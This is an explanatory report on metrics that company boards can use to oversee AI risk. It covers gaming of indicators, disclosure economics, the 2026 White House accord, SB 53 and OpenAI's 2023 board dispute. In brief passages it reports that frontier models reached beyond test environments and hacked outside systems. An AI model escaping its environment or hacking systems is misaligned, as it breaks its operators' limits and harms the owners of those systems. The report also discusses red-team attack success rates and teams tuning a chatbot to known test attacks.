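# Board-level metrics for AI risk that management cannot easily game

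## What is a board-level AI risk indicator?

A board-level AI risk indicator is a number, reported regularly to a company's directors, that shows whether the danger from the company's AI systems is rising or falling. Examples include the share of deliberate attacks that get past a chatbot's defences and the number of customers harmed by faulty automated decisions. Aviation and nuclear power have refined this kind of measurement for decades, but the practice is young in AI, and researchers have written far more about measuring risk inside a company than about what reaches its directors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) surveys unsolved problems at each stage from planning to mitigation, but leaves out recording and reporting to keep the task manageable.

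One difficulty with reporting to a board is that the people who compile the numbers are usually the people whose work the numbers measure.

### What directors do, and what they read

A board of directors oversees a company's chief executive and answers to its shareholders, but does not run the business. The corporate governance principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, were revised in 2023. They make the board responsible for guiding strategy, monitoring managers, replacing the chief executive when necessary, and deciding what kinds of risk the company will accept and how much. In some countries a few executives sit on the board with the outside directors, while in others the executives have a separate management board.

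Most boards of listed US companies have eight to 12 directors and three or four committees (Jones 2025, *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*). One committee, usually the audit or risk committee, looks at risk in detail. Outside directors work part-time. In *Time Commitment*, a survey by the executive search firm Egon Zehnder, most respondents said a single directorship takes 20 to 40 days a year, including meetings, preparation and informal conversations. According to the OECD principles, outside directors normally lack senior managers' access to information.

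A director's picture of the company depends on a few hours with the board pack, the set of papers that managers write and directors receive before each meeting, and an AI system may get one line in it. Gearing-Bell's *Board reporting* relays a study of 1,676 organisations, presented at the Chartered Governance Institute's conference, which found that the average pack ran to 220 pages in 2025, up 27% since 2019. "Poor" or "weak" packs outnumbered good ones, and there was little confidence that directors read packs to the end. The Institute's *Effective Board Reporting* also describes many organisations as struggling with overloaded packs.

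An invented example shows how a company might arrive at that line. The company runs 40 AI systems. Most sort documents or draft text, but one is a customer-service agent, a chatbot that can open accounts and issue refunds, and it handles 2 million conversations a month. An engineer samples 100,000 of those conversations and finds ten in which the agent revealed details of another customer's account. That is one in 10,000, or about 200 such conversations a month if the sample is typical. The engineer also knows that the sample contained only English-language chats.

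The engineer tells a team leader, who enters "0.01%" in a weekly note. The manager who answers for the agent (the *risk owner*) passes the figure to the central risk function and adds that a fix is under way. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that in most industries this team challenges managers and prepares the risk information for executives and the board. Here it merges the agent's figure with those of the other 39 systems, the executives agree the wording, and the board's risk committee receives a yellow square. Such colour-coding is standard advice. *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010) recommends green, yellow and red to show directors which indicators need attention. Nobody has manipulated anything yet, but the committee does not learn about the 200 customers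 or the caveat about English.

Companies can open other routes for information to reach the board. Under the OECD principles, internal audit, the staff who check controls across the company, should report to an independent board committee. The principles also favour giving outside directors access to the chief risk officer and to independent advice at the company's expense. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces one AI developer's policy, which makes a single employee responsible for telling directors each quarter how the company's models score on the benchmarks it has chosen. The paper calls this rudimentary and scores it at 10%.

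### The vocabulary

*Risk tolerance* is the level of risk the board has said it will not exceed. Campos and colleagues prefer to state it as probability times severity over a period, but where severity is hard to measure, they accept the probability of a described event. The example company's board might set a limit of a 1% chance a year that the agent exposes the data of more than 10,000 customers. Aviation has a much older tolerance. In the United States, the regulator sets it at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance when Campos and colleagues wrote their paper.

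Companies cannot directly measure a 1% chance of something that has not happened, so they track *key risk indicators*, or KRIs. A KRI is a measurable sign that a risk is rising or falling, with a threshold at which the company should act. For the agent, one KRI is the number of customer accounts it can open without human approval, because that number limits how bad a leak could be. For a company that builds frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, the main KRIs measure what a model can do. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks.

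A *key control indicator*, or KCI, measures how well a safeguard works. If testers try 500 times to trick the agent into revealing someone else's details and succeed 15 times, the 3% attack success rate is a KCI. Campos and colleagues pair the two kinds of indicator so that a riskier system has to meet a stricter standard of control.

The *threshold* is the value at which a metric triggers a response the company has already agreed on. For example, if the attack success rate rises above 2%, the agent can't open accounts until the rate comes down. Beasley and colleagues insist that a company settle the action plan and the trigger point together. Unlike a tolerance, a threshold applies to something a company can count this month. A model of how harm comes about connects the two, but for AI that connection is weak. Campos and colleagues concede that practitioners currently struggle to connect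 a benchmark score to a probability of damage.

*Leading indicators* are signs that come before harm, and *lagging indicators* count harm that has happened. Confirmed leaks of customer data are lagging. A leading indicator for the same risk is the number of times a filter stops the agent from opening the wrong account. Beasley and colleagues advise finding leading indicators by starting from a past loss and working backwards through the intermediate events to the root cause; the nearer an indicator is to the root cause, the more time managers have to act. Their example is a company that fears breaching the terms of its loans. Falling sales and shrinking cash give some warning, but trouble in its customers' industries gives earlier warning.

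Writers disagree over whether a lagging measure can be a KRI. Beasley and colleagues define KRIs as early signals and class past results as *performance* indicators. Campos and colleagues require only that a KRI be a proxy for a risk, and they include real-world incidents among the things to track after release. The broader definition suits AI better because, for many AI risks, nobody yet knows which early signs are reliable.

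*Coverage* is the share of systems or activity that a test or monitor examines. The engineer's sample covered 5% of the month's conversations. If testers have attacked 12 of the company's 40 systems, that test's coverage is 30%, and the average attack success rate describes only those 12. Low coverage also makes lagging indicators look better, because a company that examines less of its activity finds fewer problems.

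Directors need only a few of these indicators. Beasley and colleagues would send the board those for the largest exposures and leave the rest to the managers who use them daily. They also warn that a poorly designed KRI can create a false sense of security. Even good indicators seldom settle a question by themselves. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, use a phrase from earlier research on public services to describe most indicators as "tin openers rather than dials", meaning that they prompt an inquiry but give an incomplete reading.

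### Gaming

*Gaming* is improving a reported number without reducing the risk it is meant to measure. Some of the best evidence comes from Bevan and Hood's study of the English National Health Service. From 2001, the government gave each hospital and ambulance trust, the local units of the service, a public star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets, and managers of poorly performing trusts risked dismissal. Much of the data came from the trusts themselves, and nobody audited it systematically.

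The simplest way to game an indicator is to choose a flattering one. The managers of the customer-service agent could report privacy complaints, which are few because most customers never learn that a stranger saw their account, and omit the leak rate measured from the logs. Common advice makes this easy. Beasley and colleagues suggest that a company start by asking each risk owner to propose one or two KRIs for their own risk, although they also call risk owners the least objective source of data and warn that in-house experts favour metrics they are already comfortable with.

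A manager can also keep the measure and change its definition or threshold. English ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and the share of emergency calls logged as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50% across trusts. Some hospitals that had to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours moved trolleys into hallways and counted them as beds. With AI, a manager could decide that revealing only a name and postcode no longer counts as a leak, or raise the red line from 2% to 4% in the quarter when the rate reaches 3%.

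Management can game an indicator without changing its definition by changing behaviour to suit the measure. Hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when the government measured emergency waiting times. One major hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years. An AI team does something similar when it trains the agent to refuse the exact wording of the 500 test attacks but leaves it vulnerable to attacks outside the test.

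The last form is filtering news on its way up. The indicator may be sound, but a troubling reading may arrive late, without its context, or not at all. Campos and colleagues describe how the incentive to report good news at each level of management can leave executives with a small fraction of the information they need. If each of four levels passes on two of every three worrying findings, about a fifth reach the top.

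The English targets had some value despite gaming. In 2002, 23% of emergency patients spent more than four hours in the department, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. The national auditors also found evidence that patients were more satisfied. Yet in 2004–05 official figures showed that 96% of patients were dealt with within four hours, while only 77% of patients in a survey recalled being dealt with that quickly. Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was real. Similarly, a director who reads that the agent has met its 2% limit cannot tell whether all is well, the team has neglected something that nobody measures, the team has met the limit in a way that defeats its purpose, or somebody has altered the data.

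Altering the data is lying, which is worth distinguishing from gaming, though Bevan and Hood treat the two together. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes, which left a spike in the records just below the limit. Honest optimism is at the opposite extreme from lying. Flyvbjerg's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) separates *optimism bias*, a sincere tendency to expect things to go better than experience warrants, from *strategic misrepresentation*, which is deliberate. He expects strategic misrepresentation to explain more where political and organisational pressure is high.

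Lying, gaming and optimism overlap. Flyvbjerg and colleagues' *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) defines a lie as a statement intended to deceive, and by that definition a manager who picks a true but flattering figure to mislead the board is lying too. An engineer who tunes the agent to a familiar test may sincerely believe that it is getting safer. A rough way to tell a false number from a gamed one is to have an outsider repeat the calculation from the raw records. The result won't match a false number but will usually match a gamed one, because the arithmetic was correct. Comparing old forecasts with what happened reveals optimism.

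### When is an indicator hard to game?

Any indicator can be gamed. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) calls gaming "almost inevitable", particularly for metrics with too much power, and Bevan and Hood count game-proof design among the heroic assumptions behind government by targets. A board can still ask for indicators that are *hard to game*, meaning that improving the number without reducing the risk would be worse for management than reducing the risk, taking into account money, staff time and the chance of being caught.

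The idea comes from strategic classification, the mathematical study of people who adjust their behaviour to pass a test. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, start from the field's central result: in a single encounter, people take the cheapest route over the line, and if faking is cheaper than improving they fake. Then they repeat the test. Real improvement partly lasts until the next round, whereas faking has to start again from nothing. Let I be the cost of a unit of real improvement and G the cost of faking the same unit. Let γ be the fraction of an improvement that survives to the next round, and β the weight the person gives to the next round compared with this one. Huang and colleagues prove that nobody ever chooses to improve if

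(1 − βγ) × I > G.

Suppose a real fix to the agent takes 100 units of effort and faking it takes 30. If there is only one test, managers do better by faking. But if 90% of the fix survives to the next quarter and managers weigh next quarter at 0.9, then βγ is 0.81 and the net effort of the real fix, after counting what it saves next quarter, falls to 19. Managers can then do better by making the real fix, provided the board sets a sensible threshold. In the simplest version of the model, which has one pass mark, managers return to faking if the mark takes too much effort to maintain honestly. A board that demands an attack success rate of zero may therefore get faked results.

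This theorem describes an idealised agent with known costs, and nobody has tested it on a board, but it identifies two conditions that favour gaming: short-sighted managers and fixes that decay quickly. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, show that no scoring formula can encourage the work the evaluator wants if people can raise their score more by shifting that effort to other work. For the agent, reweighting the dashboard will not help while memorising 500 test attacks remains the easiest way to a better score. Fresh attacks each quarter, from people outside the team, would make memorising harder.

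The model assumes that managers must give something up each time they fake a number, which is true when they cancel operations or borrow staff. The assumption fails when they change a definition. Once the company has decided that a name and postcode do not count as a leak, the number stays lower every quarter without further sacrifice, so measuring more often does nothing to discourage this kind of faking.

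## What are boards told about AI risk today?

Managers can quietly redefine a leak only where nobody outside the company has fixed the definition, and outsiders have fixed very few definitions. The main legal rules, and the agreement that six US companies signed at the White House in September 2026, mostly require that the people who run the controls have a way to report to the directors. They let the company decide what is reported.

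### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with one page of text. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI (part of SpaceX), Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments, and the accord's wording on hacking follows those disclosures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

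Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company accepted:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
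- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this. It receives reports from the teams that operate the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it ensures that the company deals with the problems they find.

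The text of Trump's voluntary AI safety pact refers to a committee of each company's own directors. His remark that a board would oversee the safety of AI tools, relayed in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), could suggest a new national body instead.

On paper, this arrangement is better than the one in the invented company with the customer-service agent, where a single figure passed through four sets of hands and arrived as a yellow square. A committee that hears separately from the engineers, the internal checkers and an outsider can compare their accounts. But the accord's test is whether controls are "operating as intended", and a weak control can pass it. The agent's privacy filter might work as designed in English while nobody has designed one for Spanish. All three reports to the committee could then be favourable and accurate despite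 that gap.

The September text had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board review is softer, since each company "will aim" to have its independent committee meet by the end of January to review compliance with the accord.

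The dates also limit what that meeting can achieve. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired on the last day of December would have a month before the committee met, so directors might have no findings to read. They could still complete a compliance review without any measurements of a model, because they would only need to confirm that the company has a team, an auditor and a set of standards.

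The accord does not specify which indicators the committee should see, how often it should see them, or what reading should make it act. The December statement refers to monitoring "critical areas", a term Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined. The September text had named cyber, biological and chemical threats. Wheeler (2026) argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. According to TechSpot, they apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI assurance, complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define independence for auditors.

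The accord also carries no penalty for falling short. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but finds that it leaves some questions open. Because the accord is voluntary, a board committee that wants better information than it calls for will have to ask for it.

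### What the law requires directors to receive

In the United States, the strongest general duty comes from judges in Delaware, the legal home of most large listed companies. The *Caremark* case of 1996 involved a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders argued that the directors should have known about the payments. The judge approved a settlement, but wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for informing them about its compliance with the law. Delaware's Supreme Court later adopted the principle. Directors breach the duty if they make no effort to set up such a system, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore the information it provides. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness, and most of these suits fail.

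*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception, and its facts matter for anyone designing board reports. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and three people died. According to the shareholder's complaint, managers had received repeated warnings about contamination in the company's plants. The board had no food safety committee, no regular agenda item on the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. According to the minutes, directors heard some favourable news about food safety but none of the bad news. The company replied that it had followed government rules and that managers had regularly briefed the board on operations.

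The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves, and regulatory inspections of the plants were no substitute. The ruling only allowed the suit to proceed, so the judges took the complaint's allegations as true, and no trial ever tested them. In 2021, a Delaware judge used the same reasoning to let a suit proceed against Boeing's directors over their oversight of aircraft safety.

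Model safety looks as central to a company whose main product is a frontier model as food safety is to an ice cream maker. The case is less clear for a retailer with a chatbot, where a court might see AI as one operational risk among dozens. In both cases, directors have a duty to have a reporting system, and a director could satisfy it with a dashboard of badly gamed numbers as long as the effort was sincere. Directors also must not ignore warnings. An indicator with a clear threshold creates a record of what they knew and when, so a cautious lawyer may prefer a vaguer board paper.

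In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that a company's officers must also watch for serious warning signs in their area and report them upwards. These Delaware rulings don't apply to every company. SpaceX, for example, moved its legal home to Texas in 2024.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which includes the risk that a model contributes to an incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the Act doesn't require a board committee or specify what board papers must contain. Developers must regularly send California's emergency services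 office summaries of the risk from models they use internally, but the Act doesn't require them to send such summaries to the board. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

SB 53 does give directors one kind of information. Large developers must give employees who work on safety risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a particular officer or director, the company need not share it with that person. The reports are valuable because they come from somebody other than the manager responsible for the risk. They are a poor source of trends, though, because a quarter with no reports could mean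 that the models are behaving well or that the staff don't trust the channel.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which can show compliance by signing a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories to the code's safety chapter commit to giving a board committee, or another suitable independent body, responsibility for overseeing how the company manages severe risks. That body must also receive assurance, from inside the company and, where appropriate, from outside it, about whether the company's risk processes are adequate. Judging adequacy is harder than checking whether controls operate as intended, because it also involves judging their design. The code doesn't specify what evidence would show that the processes are adequate. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, Meta refused,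 and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent for AI developers, but its rules apply to companies that use AI. The UK Corporate Governance Code covers companies in the main listing categories of the London Stock Exchange, which must comply or explain why they have not. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, the board must declare in the annual report whether the company's *material controls* were effective at the balance sheet date, and describe any that were not. The company decides which controls are material. The Financial Reporting Council, which writes the code, suggests in its guidance that boards consider controls over new technology, such as AI.

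Directors need some evidence about each material control to sign that declaration, so it is the closest these rules come to requiring control indicators. The first declarations are due in annual reports published in 2027. They share a weakness with the English hospital example, because they describe the controls on one known date. A company could retest the agent's defences in December, fix what it found and declare the control effective, even though it had been ineffective for the previous 11 months. The code also expects the board to monitor controls through the year, so directors can reasonably ask for monthly figures.

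### What developers promise in their own policies

Because the laws leave so much to the companies, their own published policies are the best public evidence of what they intend their boards to see. In December 2025, the French nonprofit SaferAI assessed 12 of these policies, which the companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul where AI developers promised to explain how they would handle severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each policy on 65 weighted criteria covering how the company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that work. SaferAI published a quotation and its reasoning for each score.

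Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. To work out what was feasible, SaferAI also calculated that a company that matched the best score achieved on each criterion would have scored 54% overall.

The gap was largest in governance, the part that includes the board, where the median score was 20%, against 75% for the imaginary company that combined developers' best practices. That suggests most developers could improve a good deal by copying their competitors, without waiting for research. In risk analysis, even the combined best practices scored only 39%. One explanation in the paper is that governance can borrow from other industries, while some of the science needed to measure AI risk doesn't exist yet.

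The results for independent checks inside the companies were worse. Seven of the 12 policies scored zero for involving internal audit. Only Anthropic's policy described a dedicated risk executive in detail, and it scored 75%. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. The other eight policies contained too little to score, so the median was zero. These gaps affect directors because a board would normally ask internal audit or a senior risk officer when it doubts what a product manager has told it.

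A board that did get regular reports would also struggle to judge them against these policies. Every company scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance. Many limits used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions, so managers could claim to meet them without gaming a metric. The policies hedged major decisions, including whether to pause development, with phrases like "may consider". Several companies measured their risk against competitors', so their relative risk could stay the same while the whole industry became more dangerous. Some had weakened their commitments between versions without clearly explaining why.

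The scores could be too low or too high, because the assessment measured whether a policy contained a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. A company might send its directors detailed risk reports every month and never mention them in public, or promise a report that nobody reads. SaferAI also graded the companies against a framework that its own staff had helped to write, and the paper acknowledges that the scoring involved subjective judgement. The assessment predates the White House accord, which commits several of these companies to internal checks and external audits that their policies lacked.

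### How many boards see AI numbers?

Outside the frontier developers, the evidence comes from surveys, most of which ask whether directors discuss AI rather than what they know about it. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 695 directors and executives in 56 countries for the 2025 edition of *Governance of AI*. Of these, 31% said AI was not on their board's agenda, down from 45% in the previous edition. Two thirds said their board had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI.

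The National Association of Corporate Directors, the main US membership body for directors, found a similar pattern among public companies in 2025. More than 60% of boards set aside time for the full board to discuss AI, up from 28% two years earlier, but only a small minority had set metrics for managers to report, so many boards seem to discuss AI without figures they can compare from quarter to quarter.

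Even the minority of boards that receive AI metrics may not be receiving measures of risk. A director could truthfully answer yes to the survey after seeing only the number of staff using an AI assistant, the hours it saves or the return on the investment. Management teams are also happiest to provide these figures. People who answer surveys from consultancies and directors' associations are probably more engaged than the average director, too, so the real share of boards with regular AI risk indicators is likely to be lower than surveys suggest.

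### The OpenAI board and what it knew

A dispute at OpenAI shows how directors can lack basic facts even at a company whose purpose includes safety. In 2023 a nonprofit board of six, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, controlled OpenAI. On 17 November four of the directors removed him, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had made it harder for the board to do its job. They gave no examples. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

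Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and one of the four, gave her account on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the board could not tell how well those processes worked or what might need to change.

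Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes such a failure. According to Hagey, Altman told the board in late 2022 that a safety panel OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three contentious features of GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested the model in India without the panel's approval. Nobody raised the test at a six-hour board meeting, and the independent directors learned of it when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway afterward.

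The number of features that had passed safety review was a control indicator, and the directors were given a figure of three when the records supported only one. Catching the error took no statistical skill, but a director had to ask for the documents behind the claim, which few part-time directors do for every line in a board pack. The test in India was harder to catch because the report should have included it but didn't, so there was no false number to check.

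OpenAI disputes much of this. After Altman's return, a new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 the company said the firm had concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also said the firm had found that the old board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. When Toner spoke out two months later, Bret Taylor, the new chair, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the issue. Taylor and another director, Larry Summers, wrote in *The Economist* that they had found Altman highly forthcoming.

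These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The review addressed why the directors fired Altman and whether they had to, and OpenAI published only a summary of it. A board could lose trust in its chief executive because he misinformed it, including about safety processes, without believing that any particular product was unsafe. Taylor and Summers were describing what Altman told them after his return, when he had good reason to be careful. None of this settles whether he misled the earlier board deliberately, since a busy, forgetful executive could have made some of the same errors.

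Later testimony complicated Toner's side as well. In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and another of the four directors, testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against the company. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing document because he feared that Altman would find a way to suppress it. Most of the supporting material came from one colleague, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever acknowledged that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. To avoid depending on management's account, the directors had relied on an unofficial one that was untested.

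In September 2024 OpenAI made its safety committee an independent board committee that could delay a model's release, much like the committee in the White House accord. Company leaders briefed the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, so directors depended on executives to pass on staff objections to the executives' own decisions. On the day the accord was signed, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

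## Why would management's reports sound safer than the facts?

In 2023, OpenAI's directors got their facts from people who benefited from sounding reassuring. Economists have studied this kind of dependence since about 1980, usually by modelling a sender who knows something, such as a manager, and a receiver who has to act on it, such as a board. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of this work into two approaches. In one, the sender can withhold information but can't lie, because the receiver can verify whatever arrives. In the other, the sender can say anything without penalty. A board pack contains figures that directors could check and judgements that they could not, and managers can slant either without inventing a number.

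### Figures a board can verify

Suppose the risk committee at the invented company wants to know the customer-service agent's attack success rate. From experience with similar systems, the directors think the rate is equally likely to be 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% or 5%. The managers know the true figure and want the directors to believe it is low. They can hand over test records that anybody could check or leave the rate out of their report.

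Directors will draw conclusions when a manager leaves out a figure, so even managers with bad figures have a reason to disclose them. Suppose rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% are equally likely, and lower is better. A manager with 1% discloses it. Directors then assume that a manager who reports nothing has between 2% and 5%, or 3.5% on average, so managers with 2% or 3% disclose too. Only 4% and 5% remain. The manager with 4% now discloses as well, so directors can conclude that any manager who still reports nothing has 5%. The board learns every rate without requiring disclosure.

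The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) applies it to a salesman whose customers assume that anything he omits about a product is unfavourable. The argument also covers vague statements, as long as they are true. A manager who writes "below 5%" when the records support an exact number gives the directors reason to assume a figure just under 5%. By the same reasoning, they would read the yellow square in the committee's papers as the worst rate that the company would still colour yellow.

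Real managers withhold a lot of information, so some assumption in the argument must often fail. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examined why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would cost their companies nothing to release. One of his answers is that outsiders can't be sure the managers have it.

The effect is easy to see with the agent. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody tested it this quarter. If managers with 4% and 5% stay silent, silence can come from an untested agent (probability 0.5, expected rate 3%), an agent tested at 4% (probability 0.1) or one tested at 5% (probability 0.1). The directors' best estimate is the average of these cases:

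(0.5 × 3% + 0.1 × 4% + 0.1 × 5%) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 3.4%

If directors assume a 3.4% rate when a manager says nothing, a manager with a 3% rate does better by disclosing it, while managers with 4% or 5% do better by staying silent. Jung and Kwon reach a similar result in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), where investors can't tell whether a silent manager has no information or is withholding bad news, so managers disclose only part of what they know.

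A board can make this concealment harder by making it less plausible that management doesn't know the rate. If the chance that nobody ran the test falls from one in two to one in ten, the same calculation gives a silent manager an estimated rate of 4.3%. The manager with a rate of 4% now reports it, and only the one with 5% stays silent. Compulsory testing would therefore bring out more bad news even from managers who are no more candid than before.

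In Dye's model, managers lack information by chance, but real managers can also choose not to collect it. A team that expects a bad result may prefer not to run a test if internal audit might find the records. The engineer who checked the agent's conversations for leaks sampled only chats in English, so the managers could truthfully tell the board that they knew of no leaks in Spanish. OpenAI's independent directors had a related problem with Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. They could not infer anything from the silence because they did not know there was a test to report.

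### Judgements a board cannot verify

Many statements about AI risk, such as "the remaining risk is moderate" or "our defences are adequate", have no record behind them that could show whether they are true. Economists call such statements *cheap talk* because the speaker can make them freely and nobody can verify them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the receiver learns only a range within which the truth lies, and that the range can be narrower when the two sides want similar things.

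A standard example shows why reports come in bands rather than exact scores. Suppose a system's true risk is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10. The directors want a response that matches the risk, and the managers want one that is a point weaker. Both sides mind large mismatches much more than small ones. Exact scores would not stay reliable, because a manager who sees a risk of 8 would report 7, the directors would learn to add a point, and the manager would then report 6.

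Two words can remain informative if "acceptable" covers scores from 0 to 7 and "high" covers the rest. Directors respond to "acceptable" at 3.5, the middle of its band, and to "high" at 8.5. A manager whose system scores exactly 7 wants a response of 6, which is equally far from both. Managers with lower scores therefore prefer "acceptable", those with higher scores prefer "high", and nobody gains by switching words.

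If b is the gap between what the two sides want, as a share of the whole scale, the largest possible number of bands is the largest whole number N for which

2N(N − 1) × b < 1.

On a ten-point scale, a gap of one point gives two bands, and a gap of 0.2 points gives five. With a gap of 2.5 points or more, there is only one band, so the directors learn nothing. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the original proof that such bands exist and gives a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

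A company may report risks in green, yellow and red because the colours are easy to read, but three levels may also be as much detail as directors can believe. Replacing them with a score out of 100 would add digits without adding information. To learn more, the board has to bring the managers' interests closer to its own or ask for something it can check.

Both models assume the board knows which way managers lean and allows for it, so its beliefs are right on average, even though it can't tell a 1 from a 6. The models therefore explain silence and vagueness better than they explain falsely cheerful reports. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* comes closer to explaining those reports, because its sender can lie but faces consequences such as guilt or the risk of exposure. Nearly every sender then exaggerates, and claims pile up at the favourable end of the scale. An experienced director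 discounts them but still can't separate the systems that share the top rating. A new part-time director may not know to discount them.

### Boards that monitor harshly

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) presents a model in which toughness backfires when a board uses it to try to close these gaps. The model relies on the fact that directors both advise and monitor the chief executive.

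In the model, shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns something about a major decision, such as whether to enter a new line of business, and chooses whether to share it with the board. The board does some research and decides how hard to monitor. The harder it monitors, the more likely it is to make the decision itself. Otherwise, it advises the chief executive, who decides.

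When the chief executive shares information with the board, he gets better advice. But the information also helps the board see other options and overrule him, which he dislikes because he values control and would lose authority over his staff. Independent boards monitor more closely, so beyond some degree of independence he expects to lose more from being overruled than he would gain from better advice, and he tells the board nothing. Shareholders can then do better with a friendlier board that knows more.

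Adams and Ferreira assume that a board can't punish a chief executive for withholding information, because part-time directors may not know what information they need. If there is a good chance that the chief executive has nothing to share, punishing silence isn't worthwhile. The same uncertainty about whether there is anything to share protects the manager with a bad test result in Dye's argument.

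One remedy in the paper is to separate advising from monitoring. Germany and some other European countries have a management board and a separate supervisory board, so a chief executive can speak freely to advisers who have no power to overrule him. Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee achieves some of the same separation within a single board. The split makes advice better informed, but it gives the chief executive no new reason to confide in the monitors, so they need their own sources. The White House accord promises board committees separate reports, which would provide some. The paper's model omits such sources and treats the chief executive as the main source of inside information.

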